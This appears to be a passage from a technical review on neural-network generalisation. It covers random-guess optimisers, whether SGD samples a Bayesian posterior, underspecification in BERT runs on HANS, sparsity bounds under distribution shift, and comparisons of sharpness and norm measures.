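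Stability can favour a less degenerate minimum. In the example of the valley and the bowl, the posterior eventually favours the valley. But the valley's curvature is 200, so gradient descent can't settle there at a learning rate above 0.01, while the bowl remains stable at learning rates up to 100.

### Networks found by guessing

If gradient descent is responsible for generalisation, networks that fit the data without it should generalise badly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this with several optimisers that use no gradients. The simplest, Guess and Check, draws every weight at random and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training examples correctly.

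Chiang described the design in the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. The network was a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with over 10,000 parameters. Its weights came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and it had to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. Larger samples are impractical because a random labelling matches 16 examples with probability 1 in 65,536 and 32 examples with probability 1 in 4.3 billion.

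Some settings of this network classify every training example correctly and all 10,000 test examples wrongly. Guessing did not produce such settings, and the guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD to a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues' explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions which generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those which generalise badly.

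The result depends on comparing networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues normalised each network's weights, sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared accuracy within bins. Chiang acknowledged in the slides that SGD would do much better without the bins, since guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses. For larger samples, the group used local searches, such as changing one weight at a time, and again got accuracy similar to SGD's. This is evidence against gradients having a special role, but it does not test the volume hypothesis, because these searches do not sample at random from the networks that fit the data.

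Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with how SGD had been initialised. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the networks trained by SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and those found by guessing averaged 82.8%. With the standard initialisation, which gives wider layers smaller random weights, the SGD networks averaged 96.3%.

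The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number leaves every classification unchanged. It does affect SGD, because large initial weights produce large scores. By the time the last training example is classified correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradients are nearly zero, so training nearly stops while some examples are still close to the decision boundary.

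These numbers partly support both sides. Chance accuracy is 50%, so networks chosen only for fitting 16 images achieve most of SGD's improvement over chance. But their error rate is 17.2%, more than four times SGD's 3.7%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training set, and test accuracy rose in almost every case. Solutions as good as SGD's must therefore be a small minority of those that fit, which contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

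They next varied the size of LeNet and two other architectures. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but with guessing, accuracy and the number of guesses needed to find a fit were about the same at every width. Deeper networks did worse with guessing, and worse or no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they expect depth to have a different effect with more data.

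Chiang and colleagues had found that guessing improved with width. Peleg and Hein attribute the disagreement to how the loss bins were defined. Before computing the loss, Chiang's group divided each score by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. That product is a poor guide to how strongly the output responds to the input, and it is hard to compare across widths. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of that response instead, accuracy within a bin fell with width. The average accuracy over all fitting networks is a safer measure because it does not depend on either choice.

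### When a random fit generalises

A counting argument explains why guessing works. Suppose that networks computing the right function make up a fraction e^(−K) of the parameter volume. These always fit the data. A network with an error rate above t fits n independent examples with probability below e^(−tn), so on average such networks that fit the data take up less than e^(−tn) of the volume. A network drawn at random from all those that fit therefore has an error rate above t with probability at most about e^(K−tn), which is tiny once t is well above K/n. With K = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the chance of an error rate above 3% is around e^(−500). K plays the same role as description length in the Occam bound.

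*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows how small K can be in a deep ReLU network. Suppose a network w units wide and d layers deep computes the right function, and the network that fits the data is larger, with width W and depth D. One can embed the small network in the large one by giving it w units in each layer and setting the weights into those units from all other units close to zero. This constrains roughly wWD weights. The large network has about W²D weights in total, and most of them can take almost any value in the allowed range.

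Earlier proofs required weights from a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights, so the small network must keep working when all its weights shift slightly, which in general adds a factor of d. Their bound on the chance of an answer outside a fixed tolerance is proportional to wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, compared with about ten million weights. The bound still needs well over 300,000 examples to be informative. It also becomes uninformative when even a small share of labels is wrong. If a fixed share ε is wrong, the bound approaches about W·ε for deep enough networks. With W = 1,000, this equals 1 when one label in 1,000 is wrong.

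The theorem assumes that a small network explains the data, the same assumption about the world that Skalse found in the argument for low LLCs. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error of a random fit, so SGD may still do better.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that they do in one setting, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. A low-rank matrix is one whose rows are combinations of only a few patterns. The theorem covers models that multiply weight matrices together, either directly or with an odd function such as tanh between them, under the usual random distributions of weights. If weights are drawn at random until they fit the measurements, their error approaches that of weights drawn without regard to the data as the layers get wider. Earlier work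 had proved that gradient descent generalises well on such problems.

A two-by-two matrix shows why width worsens generalisation. Suppose three entries are known to be 1. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth must also be 1. But in a wide linear product, each entry is a sum of many random terms, so the four entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Matching three of them therefore gives no information about the fourth.

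Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing approaches perfect generalisation as layers are added, provided the layers are linear with a normal prior and their product is rescaled to a fixed size. A long product of random matrices is close to rank one, so the guesses already tend to be close to low-rank answers. This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding on depth in image classifiers, although the models and tasks are very different. In Alexander and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

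Gradient descent also favours low rank for another reason, which Levine explains using a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. When two linear layers start from small, suitably aligned weights, the network learns each independent pattern in the data separately. If a is the strength learned so far and s is the pattern's full strength, a grows at a rate of 2a(s − a) in suitable units of time. Starting from a = 0.001, the network half learns a pattern of strength 1 after 3.5 units and a pattern of strength 0.1 after 23. Between those times, the network's matrix is close to a lower-rank matrix that contains only the strong patterns.

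### Whether SGD samples from the posterior

Guess and Check samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior when the observed data are impossible under every setting that does not fit them and equally likely under every setting that does. If SGD reached each solution about as often as Guess and Check does, the Bayesian preference for a low LLC would also predict the results of training. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, and that the optimiser is not the main source of the bias in deep learning. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks.

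In the two-feature example with x2 = x1, gradient descent can sample the Bayesian posterior exactly. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gradient descent starts from a draw from that prior and runs until it fits the data. Training leaves w1 − w2 unchanged and moves w1 + w2 to 1, so the result is a draw from the prior restricted to the perfect fits, which is the posterior. The average error with independent features is then 1.5. If the starting weights instead have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error after training falls to 0.51, but the posterior under the original prior still gives 1.5. A Bayesian forecast therefore needs a prior that matches the initialisation.

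It also needs each region to attract runs in proportion to its posterior weight. The loss w²(1−w)⁴, used earlier, has minima at w = 0 and w = 1, and the second is more degenerate. The loss peaks between them at w = 1/3, so gradient descent with small steps goes to 0 from starts below 1/3 and to 1 from starts above it. If starts are spread evenly between −1 and 2, the ratio of runs reaching 1 to runs reaching 0 is 5 to 4, however many examples the loss averages over. The posterior also gives more weight to the region around w = 1, but the ratio of the posterior weights grows with the number of examples.

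Noise from random batches could in principle move a run between regions until the time it spent in each matched the posterior. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) assume that SGD settles into a steady state and prove that its long-run distribution follows the training loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points. Otherwise SGD in effect minimises a different function. On a level valley floor, for example, their equation implies that a run spends half as long where the noise has twice the variance, while a posterior with a uniform prior gives every point of the floor the same density.

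In the small image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise covered only 0.3 to 2% of the directions in parameter space. The two-feature example is an extreme case, because the noise acts only in the direction where both weights change equally and so never moves them along the line of perfect fits. Under squared error, even that noise vanishes at a perfect fit, because the slope on every example is zero, so the weights stay at the first perfect fit they reach.

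Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to correct the Bayesian forecast for the regions that SGD cannot easily reach. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores. In a region where the LLC is roughly constant, SGD's long-run density is then proportional to e^(−L/D), where L is the loss and

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

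Here λ is the LLC, s measures how fast SGD spreads into new regions of parameter space, and ξ is the length scale used to describe its motion. Raising the density to the power of D times the number of examples gives the likelihood, and multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives the posterior.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then grouping the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than an approximate posterior predicted. After the correction, the two distributions over clusters almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose ξ by comparing the theory with the observed SGD solutions, and the choice matters a great deal because a higher LLC makes D larger at their value of 0.5 but smaller at any value above 1. The match therefore shows that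 the formula can describe this experiment, but not that it can predict the result of a new one.

Their measurements on larger networks also suggest that a single training run explores very little. In a ResNet18 near the end of fine-tuning, the distance travelled by the weights grew as time to the power 0.004, so doubling the training time increased the distance by about 0.3%. The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter.

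Levine regards the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a central open problem, and proposes starting with deep linear networks, where the behaviour of both can be calculated. But between learning one pattern and the next, such a network lingers near a saddle point, where the usual definition of the LLC gives no value. The slope at a saddle point is zero but some directions still lead downhill, so the volume of parameters whose loss is at most the saddle's plus a small tolerance does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does.

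## The view that the training data cannot settle the question

Curvature, the LLC, description length and the implicit bias of gradient descent all depend only on the model, the training source and the training procedure, not on the source the model will be applied to later. A short argument shows that no criterion of this kind can be reliable in every case for question (b).

### Two worlds with the same training data

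Two functions, f and g, can agree on every input the training source can produce and disagree on some inputs outside it. Two worlds could then have the same training source, while the correct answers outside that source follow f in one world and g in the other.

Any rule that chooses between f and g using only the training source makes the same choice in both worlds, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. This holds even if the rule uses any amount of data, the trained parameters, the shape of the loss around them or a full record of the training run, because all of these are the same in both worlds. Randomising doesn't help, because a rule that chooses f with probability p is right with probability p in the f world and 1 − p in the g world.

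If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule for choosing between f and g will be right half the time. Suppose f and g disagree on 30% of inputs from the new source. The expected error is then 15%, whether one chooses the flatter solution, chooses the sharper one or picks one arbitrarily.

The argument is much weaker for question (a). If f and g disagree on inputs that the training source does produce, the two worlds generate different data, and a large enough held-out sample shows which function is right.

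### Green and grue

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) traces the problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In the paper's version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours from 2030 onwards.

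The usual answer is that "green" is simpler, because the definition of "grue" includes an arbitrary date. Goodman replied that this depends on the language. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". For them, the definition of "green" includes an arbitrary date. The shortest-description view has the same weakness, since a code fixed in advance could treat either word as basic.

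Aaronson and colleagues give a version with photographs. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. One function that fits the data ignores the pixel, while another gives the same answers when the pixel is red but swaps the cat and dog labels when it is yellow. A network can represent the second function almost as easily as the first.

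The main reply to the two-worlds argument is that nobody expects a real network to behave like this. The argument proves that no rule works in every possible world, but some worlds are more likely than others. If the simpler function is right nine times out of ten, a rule that chooses it cuts the expected error in the earlier example from 15% to 3%. Reizinger and colleagues cite Goldblum and colleagues (2023), who argue that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity even before training.

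The reply is reasonable, but it rests on an empirical claim about which changes of source occur in practice. Measurements on the training source cannot check that claim, so one has to test a criterion on many real changes of source and count how often it is right. The simplest function that fits the training data may also be a shortcut that the engineer did not want, even in a world with simple laws.

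### A case in which the flattest solution is wrong

In the plain two-feature example, every perfect fit had the same Hessian, so curvature could not choose between them. A small change to the model makes curvature choose, and choose badly. Let the model predict

a·b·x1 + c·x2

and let x2 equal x1 throughout training, with mean zero and variance one. The training loss is (ab + c − 1)², which is zero whenever ab + c = 1. At such a fit, the Hessian is twice the product of the vector (b, a, 1) with itself, so its trace is 2(a² + b² + 1).

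After training, the two features become independent. The expected error of a perfect fit is 2c² if the correct answer is x1 and 2(ab)² if it is x2.

| a | b | c | Hessian trace | LLC | Error if the answer is x1 | Error if the answer is x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 202.02 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |

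The flattest solution is a = b = 0 and c = 1, which relies only on x2. If x1 is the correct answer, x2 is the misleading feature, and this solution does worse than a model that always predicts zero. The LLC does not distinguish between the perfect fits, because the loss rises quadratically in exactly one direction at each of them.

Three other criteria favour the flattest solution here. It has the smallest sum of squared weights, at 1, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0). It has one non-zero weight instead of two, so it has a shorter description under a code that uses extra bits for each non-zero weight. Gradient descent with small steps from a = b = 0.01 and c = 0 also ends close to it, with c at about 0.999, because the a slope is proportional to b and the b slope to a, and both weights start tiny, while c can grow immediately. The four criteria have different justifications, but the solution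 they select is right only if the answer is x2, and their agreement is no evidence about whether the answer is x1 or x2.

The preference for x2 comes from the architecture, which gives x1 two weights in a row and x2 only one. If the engineer swapped the two inputs, all four criteria would select x1 instead, even though the data would contain the same information.

### Identical training runs with different behaviour

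These examples are small and contrived, and the argument would matter little if real training runs always selected among equally good fits in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in 2020. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with similar error on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a model must rely on a misleading feature to score best on data from the training source. For example, Winkler and colleagues (2019) described a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that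 ignored the ink would have scored worse on data from the training source. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right features scores just as well as one that uses the wrong ones, so training may return either.

The two problems predict different results when engineers repeat the training. If the best model must use the misleading feature, every run should fail in the same way. If the problem is underspecified, runs that differ only in arbitrary choices should differ in how they fail. D'Amour and colleagues therefore repeated the training of several models with different random seeds and checked that the held-out scores matched. Then they gave the models stress tests, which were of three kinds:

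- scores on separate subgroups of the data
- scores on data from a changed source, such as images with added noise
- pairs of inputs that differ in one controlled respect

They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

The clearest numbers come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which reports 100 training runs that all started from the same copy of BERT, an early transformer language model. In each run, the model was trained on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

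They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
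| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 MNLI examples. With that much agreement, chance in the selection of examples could produce a spread of up to about 0.9 points in the measured accuracy of 100 equally accurate networks. The observed spread was 1.2 points, so the networks' true accuracies on the training source were close to equal.

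Even the best runs were only modestly better than chance, since guessing scores 50% on HANS. Scores varied much less in the other five of its six main categories. The tie was also not complete, because MNLI itself contains a few pairs in which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues print one from the held-out set that all 100 networks got wrong. MNLI has too few such pairs to affect the average score much.

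McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many equally attractive minima. Later work by Juneja and colleagues (2022) supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that networks which did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs lie in a different basin of the loss from those which failed. Researchers can sort the networks into these two groups using the training loss alone, but they needed HANS to tell which group was better.

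*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), another follow-up, shows why one should check that runs are really tied. It describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a smaller language task. The standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation on the source itself was 0.21 points for the smaller and 2.08 for the larger. The smaller model's runs were nearly tied, like those of McCoy and colleagues, who used the same size of BERT. The larger model's runs differed substantially on the training source, so a spread on changed data would not by itself have indicated underspecification.

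### Language models with nearly equal loss

Reizinger and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using transformers trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They trained one group on these strings alone, a second with extra examples that broke the equal-count rule, and a third with extra examples that followed it. All the extra examples began with openings that never occur in the original strings.

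| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Average share of impossible openings completed with matching counts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses differ in the same order as the rule-keeping rates, but the differences are small, at most about 2.2 times the run-to-run standard deviation of the ordinary group. The extra examples barely changed the loss but moved behaviour nearly from one extreme to the other. Even the ordinary runs, which had no extra examples, varied by almost a factor of two.

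A sceptic could say that real language models assign some probability to every string and train on a source in which almost anything can occur, so exact ties are rare. Reizinger and colleagues answer with a theorem about in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues (2022) had described an idealised source of text for which a perfect model has this ability. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model that lacks it as follows:

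1. Copy the perfect model.
2. Find every prompt that consists of n worked examples followed by a new question.
3. After those prompts only, adjust the probabilities of the two likeliest answers so that the runner-up comes out slightly ahead.

The second model answers these prompts wrongly, but its expected loss is higher by at most about 0.69·qⁿ, where q is a number below 1 that depends on the source. The increase is tiny because long prompts of this exact form are very rare in ordinary text. With q = 0.5 and n = 20 examples in the prompt, it is below 0.0000007, too small for any practical measurement of the average loss to detect. The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and training might never produce it. Reizinger and colleagues point out that real language models do learn in context, which they attribute to the implicit bias of training.

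### Directions that training leaves free

In singular learning theory, a direction in parameter space that does not affect the loss is a sign of simplicity. But if the data come from a new source, moving the parameters in that direction can increase the model's error.

Suppose one pixel, x2, is black (x2 = 0) in every training photograph. The correct answer is x1, and the model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. The training loss is (w1 − 1)² for any value of w2, so the LLC is 1/2. In photographs from a new camera, x2 varies independently of x1, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss becomes (w1 − 1)² + w2², with an LLC of 1, and the only earlier perfect fit that is still perfect is the one with w2 = 0.

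Doubling a and halving b in the model a·b·x leaves its output unchanged on any data, whereas changing w2 is harmless only while the pixel stays black. Both models have a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 1/2 on the training source, so the LLC does not distinguish parameter changes that are harmless on all data from those that could cause errors on new data.

The value of w2 after training depends on how the model learns. Under gradient descent, the slope for w2 is proportional to x2, which is zero, so w2 keeps its starting value. Weight decay would shrink it towards zero. In a Bayesian posterior, w2 keeps its prior distribution, because the data contain no information about it. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single network drawn from the posterior has an average error of 1 on the new photographs.

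Averaging the predictions of many such networks solves the problem in this linear model, because positive and negative values of w2 cancel. But if the pixel passes through a ReLU unit, it contributes w2·x2 when that is positive and nothing otherwise. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 then adds about 0.4 to the average prediction, because there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones. A hundred such pixels would add about 40. Here the Bayesian average does worse than one network trained by gradient descent from w2 = 0, although the λ/n formula still holds on the training source. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines the risks of Bayesian averaging when the inputs change.

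### What sparsity can guarantee

To avoid the conclusion of the two-worlds argument, one has to assume something about how the new source relates to the old one. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct answer depends on only a few features of the input and that the new source resembles the old one on those features.

Suppose each input has n features, and call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of them. The learner considers only k-sparse rules and finds one that gives the right answer, yes or no, on all m training examples. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule has an error of at most ε on the new source, provided that

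m ≥ C · (d + k·log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules that use k given features. The number of irrelevant features matters little, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles log n. The assumptions are:

- The correct rule is itself k-sparse and belongs to the class that the learner considers.
- Consider all the features that either the correct rule or the learned rule uses. Their joint distribution must be the same in the new source as in the old one. All other features may change in any way at all.

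The proof is short. Whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in both sources, the rules disagree equally often in both, and the classical theorem for a single source bounds that rate.

If the distributions match only approximately, the learner needs more examples. Suppose any event with probability at least ε in the new source is at least r times as likely in the old one. The theorem then holds with ε replaced by rε in the formula. If some relevant combination of features is ten times as common in the new source, r is at most 0.1, and the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples.

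The theorem handles grue well when the inputs are the date and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green" uses only the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also uses the date, so a learner restricted to one feature cannot choose grue, even if the dates change. But someone could describe the same stones with a feature that equals the kind of stone until 2030 and its opposite thereafter. Grue would then be the one-feature rule. Aaronson and colleagues answer that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the features, which covers rotated coordinates but not an arbitrary recoding like this one.

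The theorem does not help choose between two features that match throughout training. A rule that predicts from x1 is as sparse as one that predicts from x2, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either. When the features become independent, their joint distribution changes and the theorem's condition fails. Sparsity excludes rules that combine the two features, but the two-worlds argument still applies to the choice between x1 and x2.

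Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data from 2024. They took records of 81,451 people in California and trained a linear classifier on 80% of them to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tested it on the other 20% and on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the size of the weights controlled how many columns the classifier used.

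| Columns used, on average | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifiers with 102 and 702 columns are almost tied in California, but the sparser one is 9.5 points more accurate in Texas. This is a real case in which a simplicity criterion separates models that held-out data could not. The number of columns cannot be the whole explanation, because between the last two rows it rises by only about one while accuracy in Texas falls by 1.7 points. The weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which may reduce accuracy more than the extra columns do. Data preparation may also have contributed, since columns for categories that occurred only in California were set to zero for every Texan. Aaronson and colleagues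 present the result as an association, because they compared the two states one column at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of features, and nobody knows which features the correct rule uses.

Engineers can sometimes avoid such assumptions by adding data that break the tie. In the plain two-feature example, suppose the features are independent in a small share s of the training examples. The loss along the old line of perfect fits is then 2s·w2², which is zero only for the correct solution. The choice becomes a case of question (a), and enough data will settle it. Levine poses the same problem for the one-dimensional coin game, and asks how the chance of learning "move right" changes when the coin's position is random in a small share of training episodes. But to add such data, engineers must already know which features that match in training might differ elsewhere.

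### When the unwanted solution is the simpler one

A preference for simple solutions helps only if the intended solution is simple. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the intended solution is often not simple when people train an AI system to follow human values. If a developer describes the intended behaviour in thousands of pages of rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, a rule of thumb that satisfies the text on most training inputs may need far fewer effective parameters than a faithful implementation.

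Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the argument precise with Watanabe's free energy, which can favour a solution with a lower LLC over one with a lower loss until there are enough examples. If the shortcut's LLC is lower by 100 and its loss is higher by 0.001, the posterior puts more weight on the shortcut until there are about 1.4 million examples. Training can therefore favour the unwanted solution even though infinite data would uniquely determine the wanted one. They add that compressing a model after training, for example to run it on a phone, gives up some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

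The evidence cited for this is indirect. In an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), transformers learned a regression task from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC and later moved to one with a higher LLC, as the free energy calculation would suggest. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised. The experiment supports the claim that training can pass through a simpler solution on the way to a more accurate one, but it is not an example of a harmful shortcut. The free energy calculation is also about Bayesian learning, and its link to SGD is as uncertain here as elsewhere.

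In this argument the shortcut has a higher loss than the intended solution, so enough data will rule it out. An exact tie is worse, because if the shortcut has the lower LLC, the posterior odds in its favour keep growing as more data is collected from the same source. If its LLC is lower by 1, ten times as much data makes those odds ten times as high. Levine notes that singular learning theory does not establish whether the favoured solution is the intended one or a shortcut that fails on data from other sources.

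## Comparisons across many trained networks

Researchers can also judge a criterion by training many networks and checking whether it correctly ranks how well they generalise. Several groups have done this since 2019, mostly for measures of sharpness and for norms, which summarise the size of the weights. Their results disagree, partly because they built their collections of networks differently.

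### Scoring a measure

The usual score for a measure is Kendall's τ. To compute it, researchers count the pairs of networks in which the one with the higher value of the measure also has the higher test error, subtract the number of pairs in which it has the lower error, and divide by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.5 means that the measure puts 75% of pairs in the right order.

A fair comparison of sharpness requires networks with the same training loss, because many measures of sharpness fall as the loss falls. Suppose a linear classifier with the logistic loss classifies a training example with a margin of 5, and so a loss of 0.0067. Doubling the weights raises the margin to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.000045 without changing any classifications. The curvature along the direction of the weights falls by a factor of 146, or 37 if measured relative to the size of the weights. A network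 that has trained for longer can therefore look flatter only because its predictions are more confident.

Hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, can also distort the score. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation (random changes to the training images) have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 10% and 12%. Two others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 3 and 4 and test errors of 5% and 7%. The sharper network has the higher error within each group but the lower error in all four pairs that mix the groups, so τ over the six pairs is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

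The opposite distortion makes a poor measure look good. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would have a τ of 0.362 on their networks. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the hyperparameters. The depth measure scored 0.11 on this average.

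This remedy is only partial, because in a group where only the learning rate varies, a higher rate could lower both the sharpness and the error without either affecting the other. Networks that differ only in their random seed avoid this problem, but they often have nearly the same test error, so there is little to rank. Shoham and colleagues found a τ of 0.84 for the soft rank across networks that differed in four hyperparameters. This overall score does not show how well the soft rank performs when only one of them changes.

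### The dispute over small image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 measures for each. Their main analysis covers 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (how often training randomly switches units off), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. They stopped training when the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, reached 0.01, and discarded the few networks that never reached it. They estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final losses were not exactly equal. Ranking the networks by these remaining differences gave a τ of 0.149.

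The study compared each measure with the gap between training and test error, which is close to the test error here because almost all the networks fitted the training set. It is relevant to question (a).

| Measure | Overall τ | Average τ, one hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
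| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| The true gap with random noise of 2 points added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm sums the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. Networks with larger spectral norms or more parameters tended to generalise better, contrary to the bounds that motivate those measures. Sharpness predicted generalisation best, and its relative version scored slightly higher on the one-at-a-time score than the true generalisation gap with noise added.

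The scores for individual hyperparameters weaken the case for sharpness as a cause. Where only the learning rate varied, relative worst-case sharpness scored 0.762, but the assumption that a higher learning rate generalises better scored 0.733. For weight decay the two figures were 0.741 and 0.735. For dropout, sharpness scored only 0.148, while the amount of dropout itself scored 0.969. So sharpness added little to the predictions available from the hyperparameter alone. Jiang and colleagues also calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information a measure adds when up to two of the hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, relative sharpness scored 0.054 and the path norm 0.024. The true gap with noise of 5 points scored 0.050, so the figure for sharpness is low but not negligible.

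Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction, and that an average can hide complete failures. They trained ten networks for each setting, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, until all had the same cross-entropy and made no training errors. They then compared settings that differed in exactly one respect: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples or dataset. For each change, they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted whether test error would rise or fall, leaving out differences in test error too small to distinguish from noise.

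Each of the 24 measures failed completely on at least one change, predicting the wrong direction for every pair of networks. The failures had some pattern:

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training examples would lower the error. Some bounds based on norms got this wrong for shallow, narrow networks, because the norms grew with the amount of data.
- One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when depth went from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five, with nearly all its failures on CIFAR-10.
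- Width barely affected the error. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width produced a difference larger than the noise, and no measure predicted all of those well.
- Norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed.

Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, since a measure that is right about 999 changes out of 1,000 gets the same score as one that is always wrong. But even on average, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin flip for changes of depth on CIFAR-10, while Jiang and colleagues had found several. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that such contradictions come from the choice of networks. For example, most of Jiang's networks used dropout, and theirs did not. If a correlation depends on whether the networks used dropout, it is weak evidence for a general law.

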